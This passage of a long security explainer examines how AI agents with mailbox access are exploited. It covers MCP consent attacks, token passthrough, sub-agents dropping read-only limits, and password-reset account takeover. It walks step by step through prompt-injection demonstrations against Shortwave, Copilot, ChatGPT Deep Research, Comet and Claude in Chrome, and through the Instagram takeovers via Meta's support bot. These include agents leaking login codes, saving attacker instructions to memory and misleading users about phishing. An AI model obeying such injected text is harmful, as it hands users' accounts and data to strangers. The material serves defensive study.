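When an agent connects to mail through MCP, the MCP client in its software calls an MCP server, which provides the mail tools. If the server passes requests on to another company's service, such as Gmail, it is a proxy. Ruth may then have to approve two connections, one from the agent to the proxy and one from the proxy to her mail provider. This can create a security problem if her approval of the second connection also counts, in effect, as approval of a client she has never used.

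The Model Context Protocol guidance sets out how this happens:

1. Ruth connects her agent through the proxy and gives her consent at the mail provider. The provider stores a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers his own software with the proxy as a new client, and sends Ruth a link that starts an authorisation request for it.
3. If Ruth opens the link, the provider recognises the proxy's identifier and finds the cookie, so it skips the consent screen.
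4. The proxy sends the resulting authorisation code to the attacker's software, which exchanges it for an access token.
5. The attacker uses that token to reach Ruth's mail through the proxy.

The provider checks whether Ruth has approved the proxy, and she has. But the proxy presents the same identifier for every client that connects through it, so the provider cannot distinguish her agent from the attacker's software. Similarly, the request to open a file at Tymshare had no place to specify whose authority applied.

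The attack works only if the proxy uses one fixed identifier with the provider, the proxy lets new clients register themselves, the provider stores earlier consent in a cookie, and the proxy forwards requests without first getting the user's consent itself. The specification addresses the last condition by requiring the proxy to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before sending a user to the provider. The proxy's consent page must name the client, list the scopes it requests and show where the tokens will go. The July 2026 revision of MCP also deprecates the form of self-registration involved, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

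This attack doesn't involve a language model, so a model that never obeyed injected instructions wouldn't prevent it. Nor would a perfect consent page on the proxy protect against the fake delivery notice in Ruth's inbox.

The second failure is token passthrough. Ruth's request travels from the agent to the MCP server and then to the mail provider, and each leg should have its own token. A token can name its audience, which is the service that should accept it. In token passthrough, the MCP server accepts a token without checking its audience and forwards the same token to the next service. That service may then treat it as if the MCP server had validated it.

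Token passthrough weakens several protections. Rate limits can fail if they depend on the token's audience, and the provider's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party. Someone with a stolen token can also use the MCP server as a relay. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore forbids passthrough. The client must name the service it wants a token for, the MCP server must reject any token not issued for it, and the server must get a separate token from Google if it needs to call Gmail. Binding a token to a service works only where the authorisation server supports it, as the specification acknowledges.

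MCP's rules for requesting scopes can lead clients to request more access than a task requires. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and asking for others when an operation first requires them. But if a server doesn't specify what it needs, the client requests every scope the server lists. The reasoning is that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes a task requires, so the authorisation server and the user should decide. Many users will simply agree, while others, according to the guidance, abandon the connection when they see a long list.

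Scopes also accumulate. When a client needs a new one, it should request the new scope together with all those it requested before. If Sₖ is the set of scopes after k requests and Rₖ the set that the next operation requires, the client asks for

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ Rₖ.

This spares servers from tracking each client's permissions and keeps the client from losing access it still needs. It also means the set of permissions never shrinks by itself. Gallo's rule requires authority to stay the same or narrow as one agent passes it to the next, but a single agent's authority tends to grow over the life of a connection. If Ruth's agent got permission to send email in March for a single reply, it may still have that permission when it reads a hostile email in June.

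### Sub-agents that lose a read-only limit

A read-only restriction can be lost even when every token is correct and narrowly scoped. In the invoice case from Surapani and colleagues, a summarizing agent's message led a finance agent to make a payment. Only the summarizing agent's token and the user's instruction limited the task to reading. The token did not apply to the finance agent, and the summarizing agent left the instruction out of its message.

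Such losses happen easily because agents delegate in ordinary language. A coordinating agent summarizes the user's task and gives a sub-agent the part it needs. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that often identifies the software it runs on but not the user who started the task. Surapani and colleagues call it authority drift when the permission at the end of such a chain is broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one at the beginning.

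They argue that each handover should explicitly narrow the authority. A sub-agent that retrieves and summarizes should not inherit the right to write, and permission to read a web page should not include permission to submit its forms. The limit has to be part of the credential or of a record that the tool checks, because the next agent may drop a limit stated only in the prompt when it summarizes.

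Even a perfect record of delegation would not give the payment service all the information it needs, because it would not show where the content behind a request came from. Surapani and colleagues separate this path of information from the path of authority, which runs from the user through the agents to the tool. In the invoice case, the money moved because a line in a stranger's email reached an agent that could use a payment credential.

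An agent's tools may also change after it is approved. If a company approves an agent to read calendars, somebody can later add a tool that gives it access to email or payments, without changing the agent's code. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever this happens. For a personal agent, the equivalent would be to reconsider its access to email after adding a web browser, which few people are likely to do unprompted.

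### How reading becomes disclosure

In June 2025 Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the general condition for such leaks the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. The assessment of 100 agents that Help Net Security reported used nearly the same test.

Ruth's read-only token gives the agent both private data and untrusted content, because both arrive in the same mailbox. So the safety of read access depends heavily on what other tools the agent has. Even if the agent can't send mail, data can leave through a web request or a link that the user clicks.

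In September 2025, Heinzelmann and Port of the security firm ERNW showed this in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, using Shortwave, an email client that adds an AI assistant to a Gmail account. The assistant could search the whole inbox and save notes about the user in a permanent memory. It could also open web pages if the user turned on an optional feature. Each attack began with one email to a test account, and the instructions in it could be invisible to a human reader.

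In one demonstration, the assistant found an automated message from Google's account service and put its contents into the address of a link in its summary for the user. If the user clicked the link, the text of the message went to the attacker. In another, the assistant retrieved a message from Instagram's security address and leaked its contents by opening a web page, so the user didn't have to click anything. The researchers' choice of messages matters because senders like these send reset links and login codes. The only mail access either leak needed was the ability to search and read, which a read-only Gmail token allows.

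The user didn't have to open the hostile email either. Shortwave offered one-click commands to organise the inbox or find urgent messages, which fed many emails to the model at once. The attacker's message only had to be among them.

Heinzelmann and Port also got the assistant to save instructions in its memory. One instruction made it start each later conversation by consulting a website that the researchers controlled. They could then change what the assistant did by editing the website, without sending another email. The assistant couldn't use the web feature while summarizing an email, but it could in those later conversations, so the restriction only delayed the attack.

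Another attack needed no outside channel. A phishing email caused the assistant to say the email was genuine when the user asked, and to display its links as if they led to Shortwave's own site. The lethal trifecta describes how data gets out, so it doesn't cover an agent that misleads its own user.

The attacks had limits. The same email could produce different outcomes on different runs, and it had to get past Google's spam filter. The web feature was off by default and asked for confirmation before opening a page, unless the user had told it not to ask again. Heinzelmann and Port thought it very likely that users would enable the feature and dismiss the confirmations, but did not measure this.

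Shortwave responded within a day of the report and made several changes over the following weeks. It now shows users exactly what the assistant has saved to memory, and it displays a link's full address with a warning before opening it. The warning helps only if the user reads a long address and notices that it contains part of an email. The company also instructed the model, in its system prompt, to be wary of hidden instructions. It restricted the web feature, which had made an attack possible without a click, to paying customers. The researchers did not retest that feature, and Shortwave was still considering their other suggestions for it when they published.

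In two better-known cases from the same year, data left by other routes. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot could draw on a user's mail, files and chats to answer questions. An email from a stranger could make it put private text in an image's web address, and the user's browser sent out that address when it loaded the image. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

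In September 2025, the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which could browse the web and read a user's Gmail if the user had connected it. A hostile email could induce the agent to collect personal details from other messages and include them in a web request. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or the employer's network could not block it. OpenAI had fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

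Security researchers found all three problems and demonstrated them under conditions they chose, so the cases show that the leaks were possible, but not that criminals used them. They also involved models from 2025, and some newer models follow injected instructions much less often. Restricting the routes by which data can leave is still important. Heinzelmann and Port noted that neither Google nor Shortwave displayed images in the assistant's answers, which blocked the kind of route EchoLeak used. As far as they knew, Google's assistant also couldn't open external web pages, which would rule out automatic leaks of the kind they had shown in Shortwave. These restrictions work however persuasive the hostile email is, but a vendor has to apply them to each channel separately, and a new feature may add another channel.

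### Misuse of a token and theft of a token

The attacker did not obtain a credential in any of these three cases. The agent's software made every request, and the attacker received only what the agent sent him. A thief who copies a token, perhaps from the agent's storage or a server's logs, can make requests himself without needing the model to follow an instruction. The Model Context Protocol specification notes that these requests look legitimate to the service that receives them.

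In the MCP consent attack, the proxy acts as a confused deputy when it relies on Ruth's earlier approval. The attacker then has his own token and no longer needs her agent.

Precautions against theft, such as secure storage and short-lived tokens, do little to prevent misuse. Narrow scopes help with both, because they limit what a thief can do with the token and what an injected instruction can make the agent do. They also make recovery easier. If one token with broad rights serves all of an agent's tasks, revoking it stops all of them, and people may hesitate to do that on suspicion alone.

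Revocation is also a more complete remedy for theft than for injection. Once the provider cancels a stolen token, the thief can no longer use it. If Ruth revokes her agent's token after an injection, she stops the agent, but the stranger's email is still in her mailbox, and an instruction may remain in the agent's memory. When she reconnects the agent with a new token, it can read the same email again.

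## Why reading an inbox gives the power to recover accounts

Most online services treat control of an email address as proof of identity. If Ruth forgets her password for an online shop, the shop emails her a link, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. An agent that can read her mail can read that link. So when she approves read-only access to her mailbox, she also gives the agent a possible way into many of the accounts she registered with that address, though the mail provider's consent screen doesn't list those accounts.

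### How a password reset works

Services differ in the details, but a reset by email usually takes five steps:

1. Someone opens the shop's "forgotten password" page and enters Ruth's email address. The shop can't ask this person to log in first, because the page exists for people who can't.
2. The shop finds the account with that address, generates a random secret and stores it with an expiry time.
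3. The shop emails the secret to Ruth, either as a short code or inside a link.
4. Someone types in the code or opens the link, which returns the secret to the shop.
5. The shop checks that the secret matches the stored one and is still valid. If so, that person may set a new password.

A stranger can take the first step from his own computer, since email addresses are rarely secret. He can usually finish there too, if he gets the text of the email in time. He doesn't need Ruth's mail password, or the ability to send mail as her or delete anything from her mailbox. The shop accepts the ability to read mail sent to her address as proof that someone is Ruth.

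The secret in the email therefore resembles an OAuth bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. In *The 2FA Illusion*, a survey of logins at major websites, Wang, Arora and Reiter point out that this shifts some or all of the responsibility for keeping intruders out of the account to the email provider. But the provider doesn't keep reset emails from an agent that Ruth has approved.

*Lost and Found* (Rao, 2025), a study of account recovery, uses the term "account takeover" for a successful recovery by an adversary who controls the recovery method. The adversary follows the procedure just as the service designed it. Someone who knows a user's recovery address but can't read the user's mail is much less dangerous. According to Rao, that person can spam the user with reset messages or try to lock them out.

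### Magic links and emailed login codes

Some services let people log in without a password. With a magic link, the user enters an email address, the service emails a link, and opening the link logs the user in. With an emailed login code, the user copies the code into the login page instead. On these services, being able to read the inbox is enough to log in normally as well as to recover the account.

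These logins are also harder for the owner to notice. A reset changes the password, so Ruth will find out by the time she next tries her old one. A login by link or code doesn't change her password and may not log her out. The service may send an alert about the new login, but often to the same inbox. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the inbox can delete such alerts before the user sees them. An attacker with a read-only token can't delete them, so any alerts sent there stay in the mailbox.

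Services also email codes as a second factor, which the user enters after the password. Such a code helps if a thief has stolen only the password. It adds nothing against someone who reads the inbox if the inbox can also reset the password. Wang and colleagues express this in logical notation. Let X stand for access to the account, P for the password and E for an emailed code or link, and read ⇐ as "follows from". Suppose that

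X ⇐ P ∧ E and P ⇐ E.

Suppose an account requires a password and an emailed code, and an emailed link is enough to set a new password. Anyone who can read the inbox can then get both, so access to email (E) is enough to open the account (X), or X ⇐ E, even though the settings page shows that two-factor authentication is on.

### Working out which accounts an inbox opens

Opening one account can expose something that opens another, so checking each account separately can miss part of the danger. Ismail, Symeonidou and Suchanek note in *DIVINA*, an early treatment of the problem, that someone may be able to reset one account's password through a second account, while a third may hold a backup of the first account's data. *User account access graphs* (2019) introduced the first formal model of a person's whole set-up, including accounts, devices, credentials and documents. In these graphs, an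 arrow leads from each thing that gives access to what it opens. Arrows of the same colour mark things needed together, and different colours mark alternatives.

The same idea works without a drawing. Each account has one or more methods of login or recovery, and each method is a list of things that a person must have at the same time. An account is reachable if an attacker already holds everything on at least one of its lists. Let H₀ be what he holds at the start, and Hₖ what he holds after k rounds. Then

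Hₖ₊₁ = Hₖ ∪ {x : Hₖ contains everything that some method for x requires}.

Here x can be an account or something an account reveals, such as text messages. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. The attacker never loses anything he has gained, so the order in which he opens the accounts doesn't affect the final result.

Suppose Ruth has registered eight accounts with one email address. A stranger can read everything that arrives there but has no other access. Her mobile carrier's website displays her text messages to anyone logged in to her carrier account. The table compares two versions of this example, which differ only in what the carrier requires for a reset.

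| Account | What access requires | Carrier resets by email alone | Carrier also requires a second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Email | Falls in round 1 | Falls in round 1 |
| Shop | Email | Falls in round 1 | Falls in round 1 |
| Social network | Email | Falls in round 1 | Falls in round 1 |
| File storage | Email | Falls in round 1 | Falls in round 1 |
| Mobile carrier | Email, or email and a second factor | Falls in round 1 | Holds |
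| Payment service | Email and a text message | Falls in round 3 | Holds |
| Tax account | Email and a text message | Falls in round 3 | Holds |
| Bank | Passkey | Holds | Holds |
| Accounts lost | | 7 | 4 |

In the first version, the stranger opens five accounts in round 1. One of them is the carrier account, which gives him access to Ruth's text messages in round 2. In round 3 he opens the payment service and the tax account, which both require email and a text. He opens no more accounts in round 4 because he has no passkey.

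In the second version, the carrier also asks for a code from an app on Ruth's phone, and the stranger can open only four accounts. The payment service and the tax account have the same settings as before, but the stranger can't get into them without first opening the carrier account. The result would be the same if the carrier sent its code by text message, because the stranger would need Ruth's texts to open the account that displays them.

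Ruth might well rank her carrier account among the least important to protect. It matters because someone who controls it can get into her other accounts, and the carrier's settings don't show which ones.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that no service notices anything odd and that Ruth doesn't react. It may also miss some routes into her accounts. Her file storage could contain a note with backup codes. Many passkeys synchronise through an account with Apple, Google or another provider, and Wang and colleagues note that their safety then depends partly on that account's security. If a stranger could recover that account through Ruth's email and obtain her passkeys, they could get into her bank account too. The bank in the example is also stricter than any site Wang and colleagues tested, none of which relied on passkeys alone.

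Real attackers can also change the set-up as they go. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the graphs to cover users or adversaries who add and remove credentials. For instance, a stranger who has reset the shop password could replace the recovery address with his own. Ruth could then no longer use her inbox to recover the shop account, even after disconnecting the agent.

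*I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) presents access graphs for twenty people, based on interviews in early 2020. Each graph had 30 to 59 points, though the interviewers did not try to list every account. In fourteen of the twenty graphs, the point that gave the most access was a device, most often a phone. This is plausible because a phone typically has an open mail session and receives text messages. In three cases, two email accounts served as recovery addresses for each other, so access to either was enough to open the other. The researchers concluded that participants underestimated the importance of their most critical accounts and devices. The participants were mostly young adults, with an average age of about 25, so the details may not apply to other groups.

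Hammann and colleagues also distinguish full control of a mail account from an open mail session, which may not allow someone to change the mail password. An open session is enough to reset other accounts. A read-only token gives less control of the mailbox than an open session, but its holder can still read the text of a reset email.

### How many sites accept email alone

*Email as a Master Key* (Li, Wang and Sun, 2018) examined account recovery on the world's 500 most visited websites. After removing duplicates, sites without logins and sites where they couldn't register, the researchers had 239 to test. On 213 of these, or 89.1 percent, access to the registered email was enough to reset the password.

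A new password doesn't always get an attacker in, so Li and colleagues excluded two kinds of sites from their count. They removed twelve that also required a username the attacker couldn't learn from the mailbox. To find sites that detect unusual logins, they logged in daily from one computer for a week, then tried again three weeks later with a different browser and operating system, apparently from another country. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for more proof, and they removed the seven of those that were still in the count. That left 194 sites, or 81.1 percent, where someone with access to the inbox could take over an account.

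Financial sites were the exception. Li and colleagues sampled only six, but none allowed a reset by email alone. Email providers relied more on phones, possibly because they didn't want to send users to a competitor's mailbox. The researchers proposed that email providers require a second factor before displaying a recovery email. This would also keep the email's contents from an agent that has only a mail token.

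Between August and October 2024, Wang and colleagues tested 50 prominent shopping, social media, entertainment, finance, travel and email websites. One researcher went through the login and reset procedures on each site, and another repeated them. The team then combined each site's login rules with its reset rules, as in the X ⇐ E example. Of the 50 sites, 49 allowed login with a single factor and 33 offered two-factor authentication. The table gives the number of sites on which each kind of access was enough to open an account. The row for email and texts together comes from adding up the access patterns Wang and colleagues list.

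| What the attacker can read | 49 sites with single-factor login | 33 sites with two-factor authentication on |
|---|---|---|
| Email, without resetting a password | 8 (16.3%) | 0 |
| Email, with resets | 44 (89.8%) | 6 (18.2%) |
| Text messages, with resets | 31 (63.3%) | 9 (27.3%) |
| Email and text messages, with resets | 48 (98.0%) | 25 (75.8%) |

Password resets account for most of the danger on the single-factor sites. Only eight of these sites offered login by emailed code or link, but including password resets raised the number that could be accessed through email to 44. Someone who can read a user's inbox may therefore be able to get into an account even if the site's login page never mentions email.

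With two-factor authentication on, someone who reads only email can take over accounts on fewer than one in five sites, down from about nine in ten. But only one of the 33 sites made users turn it on when they registered. Even with it on, someone who can read texts as well as email can take over accounts on 25 sites, compared with 6 for email alone, so the carrier account in Ruth's example is a realistic weak point.

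On 18 of the 33 sites, email alone could still reset the password after the user had turned on two-factor authentication. Most of these sites then required a second factor that email didn't supply. Accounts on the other six could be taken over through email alone, because those sites accepted it for both the password reset and the second factor.

Wang and colleagues did not contact customer support, and they left out checks triggered by unusual logins because sites rarely disclose how these work. They cite a broader study of recovery by Amft and colleagues, who simulated lockouts on 71 live accounts at sites with multi-factor authentication and recovered 52.1 percent of them using only the registered email address. This is much higher than 18.2 percent, perhaps because sites handle reports of a lost second factor differently from reports of a forgotten password.

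Email recovery has been common for a long time. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Bonneau and Preibusch, in which 80 percent of 150 websites let users reset a password through an emailed code or link. The three samples are too different to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that websites have moved away from email. The 2024 survey covers large, well-known sites, and some may have changed their rules since. It doesn't show whether Ruth's own shop allows recovery by email, but it suggests she should assume so if she hasn't checked.

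### Fowler's warning about agents that handle email

These surveys assumed that the attacker had access to the mailbox, typically by guessing or stealing the mail password. An agent gives the attacker another way to read the mail. In February 2026 Martin Fowler, a software developer and author, warned about this after hearing that people, some of them very senior, were letting agents sort and answer their mail.

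The first concern in *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) is that direct access to email combines all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Password resets make this worse because an attacker could tell an agent that its user had forgotten a password and then intercept the reset. Fowler borrows Willison's example of a stranger who persuades an assistant to forward reset emails to him and delete the originals.

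The version of the attack that forwards and deletes the reset email requires permission to send and change mail. Fowler's point about resets doesn't depend on either permission, as long as the email's text can get out by some other route. Deleting the email makes the attack harder for the user to notice, but the service doesn't check whether the email is still in the mailbox.

Fowler describes a safer arrangement that someone told him about. The agent can read mail but can't send it or connect to the internet. It writes draft replies and other proposed actions to a plain text file, where formatting can't hide instructions from the person reviewing it. The agent can still read every reset email, so the protection comes from blocking the ways a secret could get out. This arrangement loses much of the convenience because the user has to send every reply herself, and Fowler acknowledges that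 some risk remains.

When Fowler wrote, he had heard of no major security incident caused by agentic email, and he acknowledged that he might be alarmist. But security researchers had already shown how to make an agent fetch a login code from a mailbox.

### The demonstration on Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. In August 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, described how the agent could give an attacker access to its user's Perplexity account. Brave had a commercial interest in the result because it makes a competing browser and was developing a similar agent. It also published the method and a dated record of its exchanges with Perplexity.

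The hostile text was in a comment on Reddit, a discussion site, so the attacker did not have to send the victim an email. The user opened the page and asked Comet for a summary. The agent read the comment along with the rest of the page and followed the instructions in it:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It requested a login to Perplexity with that address, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
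3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code in a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could see them.

The attacker could then use the address and the code to log in as the user. The user only had to ask for the summary.

Willison described the attack as starting an account recovery flow, but the agent requested an ordinary login code. An attacker with access to the inbox can use either to get into the account.

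For the attack to work, the user had to be logged in to Gmail in the same browser and have a Perplexity account that accepted emailed codes. The user presumably had to be logged in to Reddit too, since the agent posted a reply there. The agent also had to follow the instructions in the comment. Filtering hostile messages out of the mailbox wouldn't have helped, because the only email involved was a genuine one from Perplexity.

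Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made an initial fix two days later, but Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack no longer appeared to work, and Brave published a week later. Further tests showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. According to Particle.news' *Brave Says Perplexity’s Comet Still Vulnerable to Prompt Injection After Patch*, Perplexity maintained that it had fixed the flaw and said it knew of no compromised data.

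Before Comet launched, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it, and the testers used four injection techniques to extract private information from Gmail (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). Perplexity later published an account of how it addressed the findings. The audit makes it less likely that Brave's result depended on a single piece of text that happened to work, although both sets of tests covered early versions of Comet.

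### The demonstrations on Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets the company's model, Claude, see and operate web pages. In August 2026 the AI security company Zenity published an attack on it that used all three kinds of email secret. Zenity's *Claude in Chrome* describes takeovers of accounts on Slack, a workplace chat service, the social network X, and Claude.ai, Anthropic's site for Claude.

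The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions to the victim's Gmail account. When the victim asked Claude to summarize the latest messages, the instructions led Claude to run the attacker's code in the browser. Because the victim was signed in to Gmail, the code could read the mailbox and keep checking for new messages. Claude still produced the summary, so the victim had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

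For Slack, the attacker's server requested a login with the victim's address. Slack emailed a confirmation code, the attack code running in the victim's browser found that email, and the attacker used the confirmation code to finish logging in. For X, the attacker started a password reset and obtained the emailed code in the same way. For Claude.ai, the attacker requested a magic link and used the secret in it to log in.

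The Claude.ai account, which the email agent had exposed, could give access to more of the victim's private data. It contained the victim's earlier chats and uploaded files, as well as any connections the victim had made to services such as Google Drive, Gmail and Calendar. These would be new items in the next round of the reachability calculation.

Zenity also shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with an account the attacker controlled. Changing the victim's password wouldn't undo this, because the attacker would open the files from his own account. This part of the demonstration required the victim to approve a plan that included Drive.

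The account takeovers required an installed extension, a signed-in Gmail session, a hostile email in the inbox, and a request that caused Claude to read it. Zenity reported that its method for running code worked whether or not the user had told the extension to ask before acting. As described, the emailed secret was enough to get into each account. A second factor that was not available through the inbox or the browser would probably have stopped the attacker.

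Zenity sent Anthropic two reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The first, from 27 December 2025, was about running code in the browser and ended a month later with the status "informative". HackerOne closed the second, from 12 January 2026, as a duplicate, although it described the account takeovers. Anthropic then told Zenity this report was not eligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity said the risks remained when it published its findings, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched.

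This seems to conflict with the browser tests in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Zenity doesn't say in its overview how often its email worked or which Claude model the extension was running. Its reports date from about half a year before Opus 5 came out, so the newer model may resist the same email even if the extension's powers haven't changed. Zenity mainly criticizes those powers, since it attributes the problem to the combination of untrusted content, strong browser tools and logged-in sessions.

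The problem affected more than one vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that researchers disclosed the same class of flaw in five agentic browsers at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. SecurityWeek describes attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in which the agent sent phishing messages through WhatsApp and placed an order on Amazon. Those attacks used the victim's existing sessions and didn't need account recovery.

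Neither Brave nor Zenity reported that anyone had used these attacks outside their tests. Criminals hijacked real Claude accounts in 2026, but by a different method. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains that malware on customers' computers had copied their session cookies, so the attackers needed neither an agent nor an emailed code. Anthropic advised those customers to remove the malware and then secure the email address attached to the account with a new password and two-factor authentication.

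### What a read-only token would have supplied

The agents in these demonstrations had far more access than an agent needs to read mail. They worked in full browser sessions, which let them request logins, open other sites and send data out. Even if Ruth's agent had only a read-only Gmail token, much of the attack would still be possible, because the attacker can do several of the steps himself.

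| Step | Comet | Claude in Chrome, Slack account | Agent with only a read-only mail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the user's address | Agent read it on the account page | Attacker had already sent an email there | An attacker who emails the user already has it |
| Request the code | Agent, in the user's browser | Attacker's server | Attacker, on his own computer |
| Read the code | Logged-in Gmail session | Logged-in Gmail session | The token is enough |
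| Get the code to the attacker | Reply on Reddit | Web request from the browser | The token doesn't provide this |
| Log in with the code | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |

The token supplies the secret in the email, the one thing the attacker can't get himself. He would still need another way to get the secret out, such as the links and web requests that leaked security messages in Heinzelmann and Port's tests on Shortwave.

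A read-only token would also have prevented some of the damage. The agent couldn't have shared the files in Drive. It would have had no direct access to Slack or X, though an attacker who obtained a code could still have logged in there.

Even a token limited to metadata would still expose codes that services put in subject lines. In the Slack takeover, Zenity's program found the confirmation code in a list of senders, subjects and short summaries of recent mail, without opening the message.

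Timing is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. Login codes often expire within minutes. Zenity's code could wait in the open browser and pick up the Slack message as soon as it arrived. An agent that reads mail only when Ruth asks for a summary may find that the code has already expired. The attacker can request another, but each attempt adds another unexpected message to her inbox, and he has to guess when the agent will next run. Reset links that stay valid for longer would give him more time. An agent that checks for new mail every few minutes, day and night, would remove most of the guesswork.

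## Support agents that can reset other people's passwords

Ruth's agent holds credentials for one mailbox, while a company's support agent may be able to restore access to any customer's account. The support agent also takes requests from people who haven't logged in, many of whom are writing because they can't. The danger, as with the salary database and the patient records, is that the requester is unauthorised. A stranger in the chat who isn't allowed to reset Ruth's password can get the agent, which is allowed to, to do it for him by asking directly, without hiding instructions in an email.

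In spring 2026, criminals did this to Meta's support assistant and took over Instagram accounts. Most of the other cases so far were researchers' demonstrations.

### The Instagram takeovers

The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts* that in March 2026 Meta had announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including password resets. The abuse began on 17 April and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May, according to an entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026).

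Krebs on Security (2026), a blog that covers computer crime, described a video of the method that pro-Iranian hackers had posted on the messaging service Telegram:

1. The attacker used a VPN, which made his connection appear to come from near the target's home town.
2. He requested a password reset for the target's account and chose to chat with the support assistant.
3. He asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was his own.
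4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. The code let him reset the password.

A video that 404 Media saw includes the same request, made in a few short sentences. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* also cites another blog, The CyberSec Guru. When an automated identity check appeared, attackers reportedly got past it with selfie videos generated from the victim's public photos.

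The hackers briefly put pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media also named the account of Sephora, a cosmetics chain. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot* names two, @hey and @jowo, that sellers were allegedly offering for more than a million dollars combined. The evidence that the method was used on any one of these accounts is mainly the hackers' own claims and the timing.

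Meta explained the incident in a letter to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026). The assistant, High Touch Support, could have the system email a reset link to a locked-out user. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly", but that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the address the requester gave matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent reset links to addresses that had never been associated with the accounts.

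The outside reports and Meta agree that the secrets reached attackers. They differ on several other points:

| Point | Outside reports | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker received | A one-time code, according to Krebs on Security; a code and then a reset link, according to The Decoder | A reset link |
| How his address came into use | The assistant linked it to the account | The system failed to reject it as a destination |
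| Effect of two-factor authentication | It stopped the attack, according to the hackers quoted by Krebs on Security; attackers bypassed it, according to The Decoder | It stopped the attacker from logging in |
| When Meta acted | The evening of 29 May, according to The Decoder | 31 May |

Part of the disagreement over two-factor authentication may come from treating a password reset as an account takeover. Engadget's early report, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers to take over Instagram accounts*, described attackers requesting resets even on accounts with two-factor authentication. That is compatible with Meta's letter, because an attacker could change the password and still be unable to log in without the second factor.

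The software researcher Jane Manchun Wong reported losing a secondary account that had two-factor authentication on, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked as hackers claim Meta only removed a UI button*. If Wong was right about the setting and the attacker used the same method, Meta's explanation is incomplete.

### How many accounts, and what Meta fixed

Meta told Maine that the incident affected 20,225 people. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* reported this as "at least" 20,225, but Meta's letter to Nebraska calls its count for that state an upper bound, and SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* says the same of the total. Meta counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had two-factor authentication off, and whose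 account an intruder had probably entered. Some of those resets may have come from the real owners. The count also leaves out accounts where an attacker changed the password but was stopped by two-factor authentication, so it doesn't give the number of wrongly issued resets.

TechRadar's article quotes Meta as saying that there was no breach and that accounts "remain secure", but the quotation is probably about a different incident, so it is weak evidence that nobody lost an account. Meta used nearly the same words in January about a bug that let an outsider trigger reset emails for some users, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Instagram denies data breach password reset emails spark leak claims* (2026). Meta said that the January bug had not exposed any credentials. In the later incident, the attacker also chose where the reset email went.

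On 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the problem. Android Authority then reported further hijackings. Users of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat and left the interface behind it working. The article cites no test confirming this. Meta's letter describes a more thorough response. It says the company disabled the assistant on 31 May, removed the faulty code path, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again. Meta also promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms.

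In September, the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported that Meta planned to offer the assistant's recovery help in more countries, after starting in the United States and Canada. The article, *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, doesn't say whether the disabled tool had returned to service.

### Whether the model was at fault

The Decoder's article calls the incident a confused-deputy attack and, at its core, a prompt injection. The confused-deputy label fits even the narrow definition, because the requester had no right to the account and the assistant had the power to reset it. The prompt-injection label is doubtful. Willison (2026) thought that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that Meta's mistake was to give a support bot the power to complete a takeover in one step. The attackers asked, without disguising anything, for a service that the assistant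 existed to provide, and a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions could still have processed the request.

Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is therefore only a partial defence. It may be true of the model and the chat software, but a recovery system has failed at its main job if it emails a reset link to whatever address a stranger supplies. Quarkslab's medical assistant had a similar fault, and the repair relied on the login session. Meta couldn't use the same repair because someone who is locked out has no session.

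### Why the requester's rights don't settle the matter

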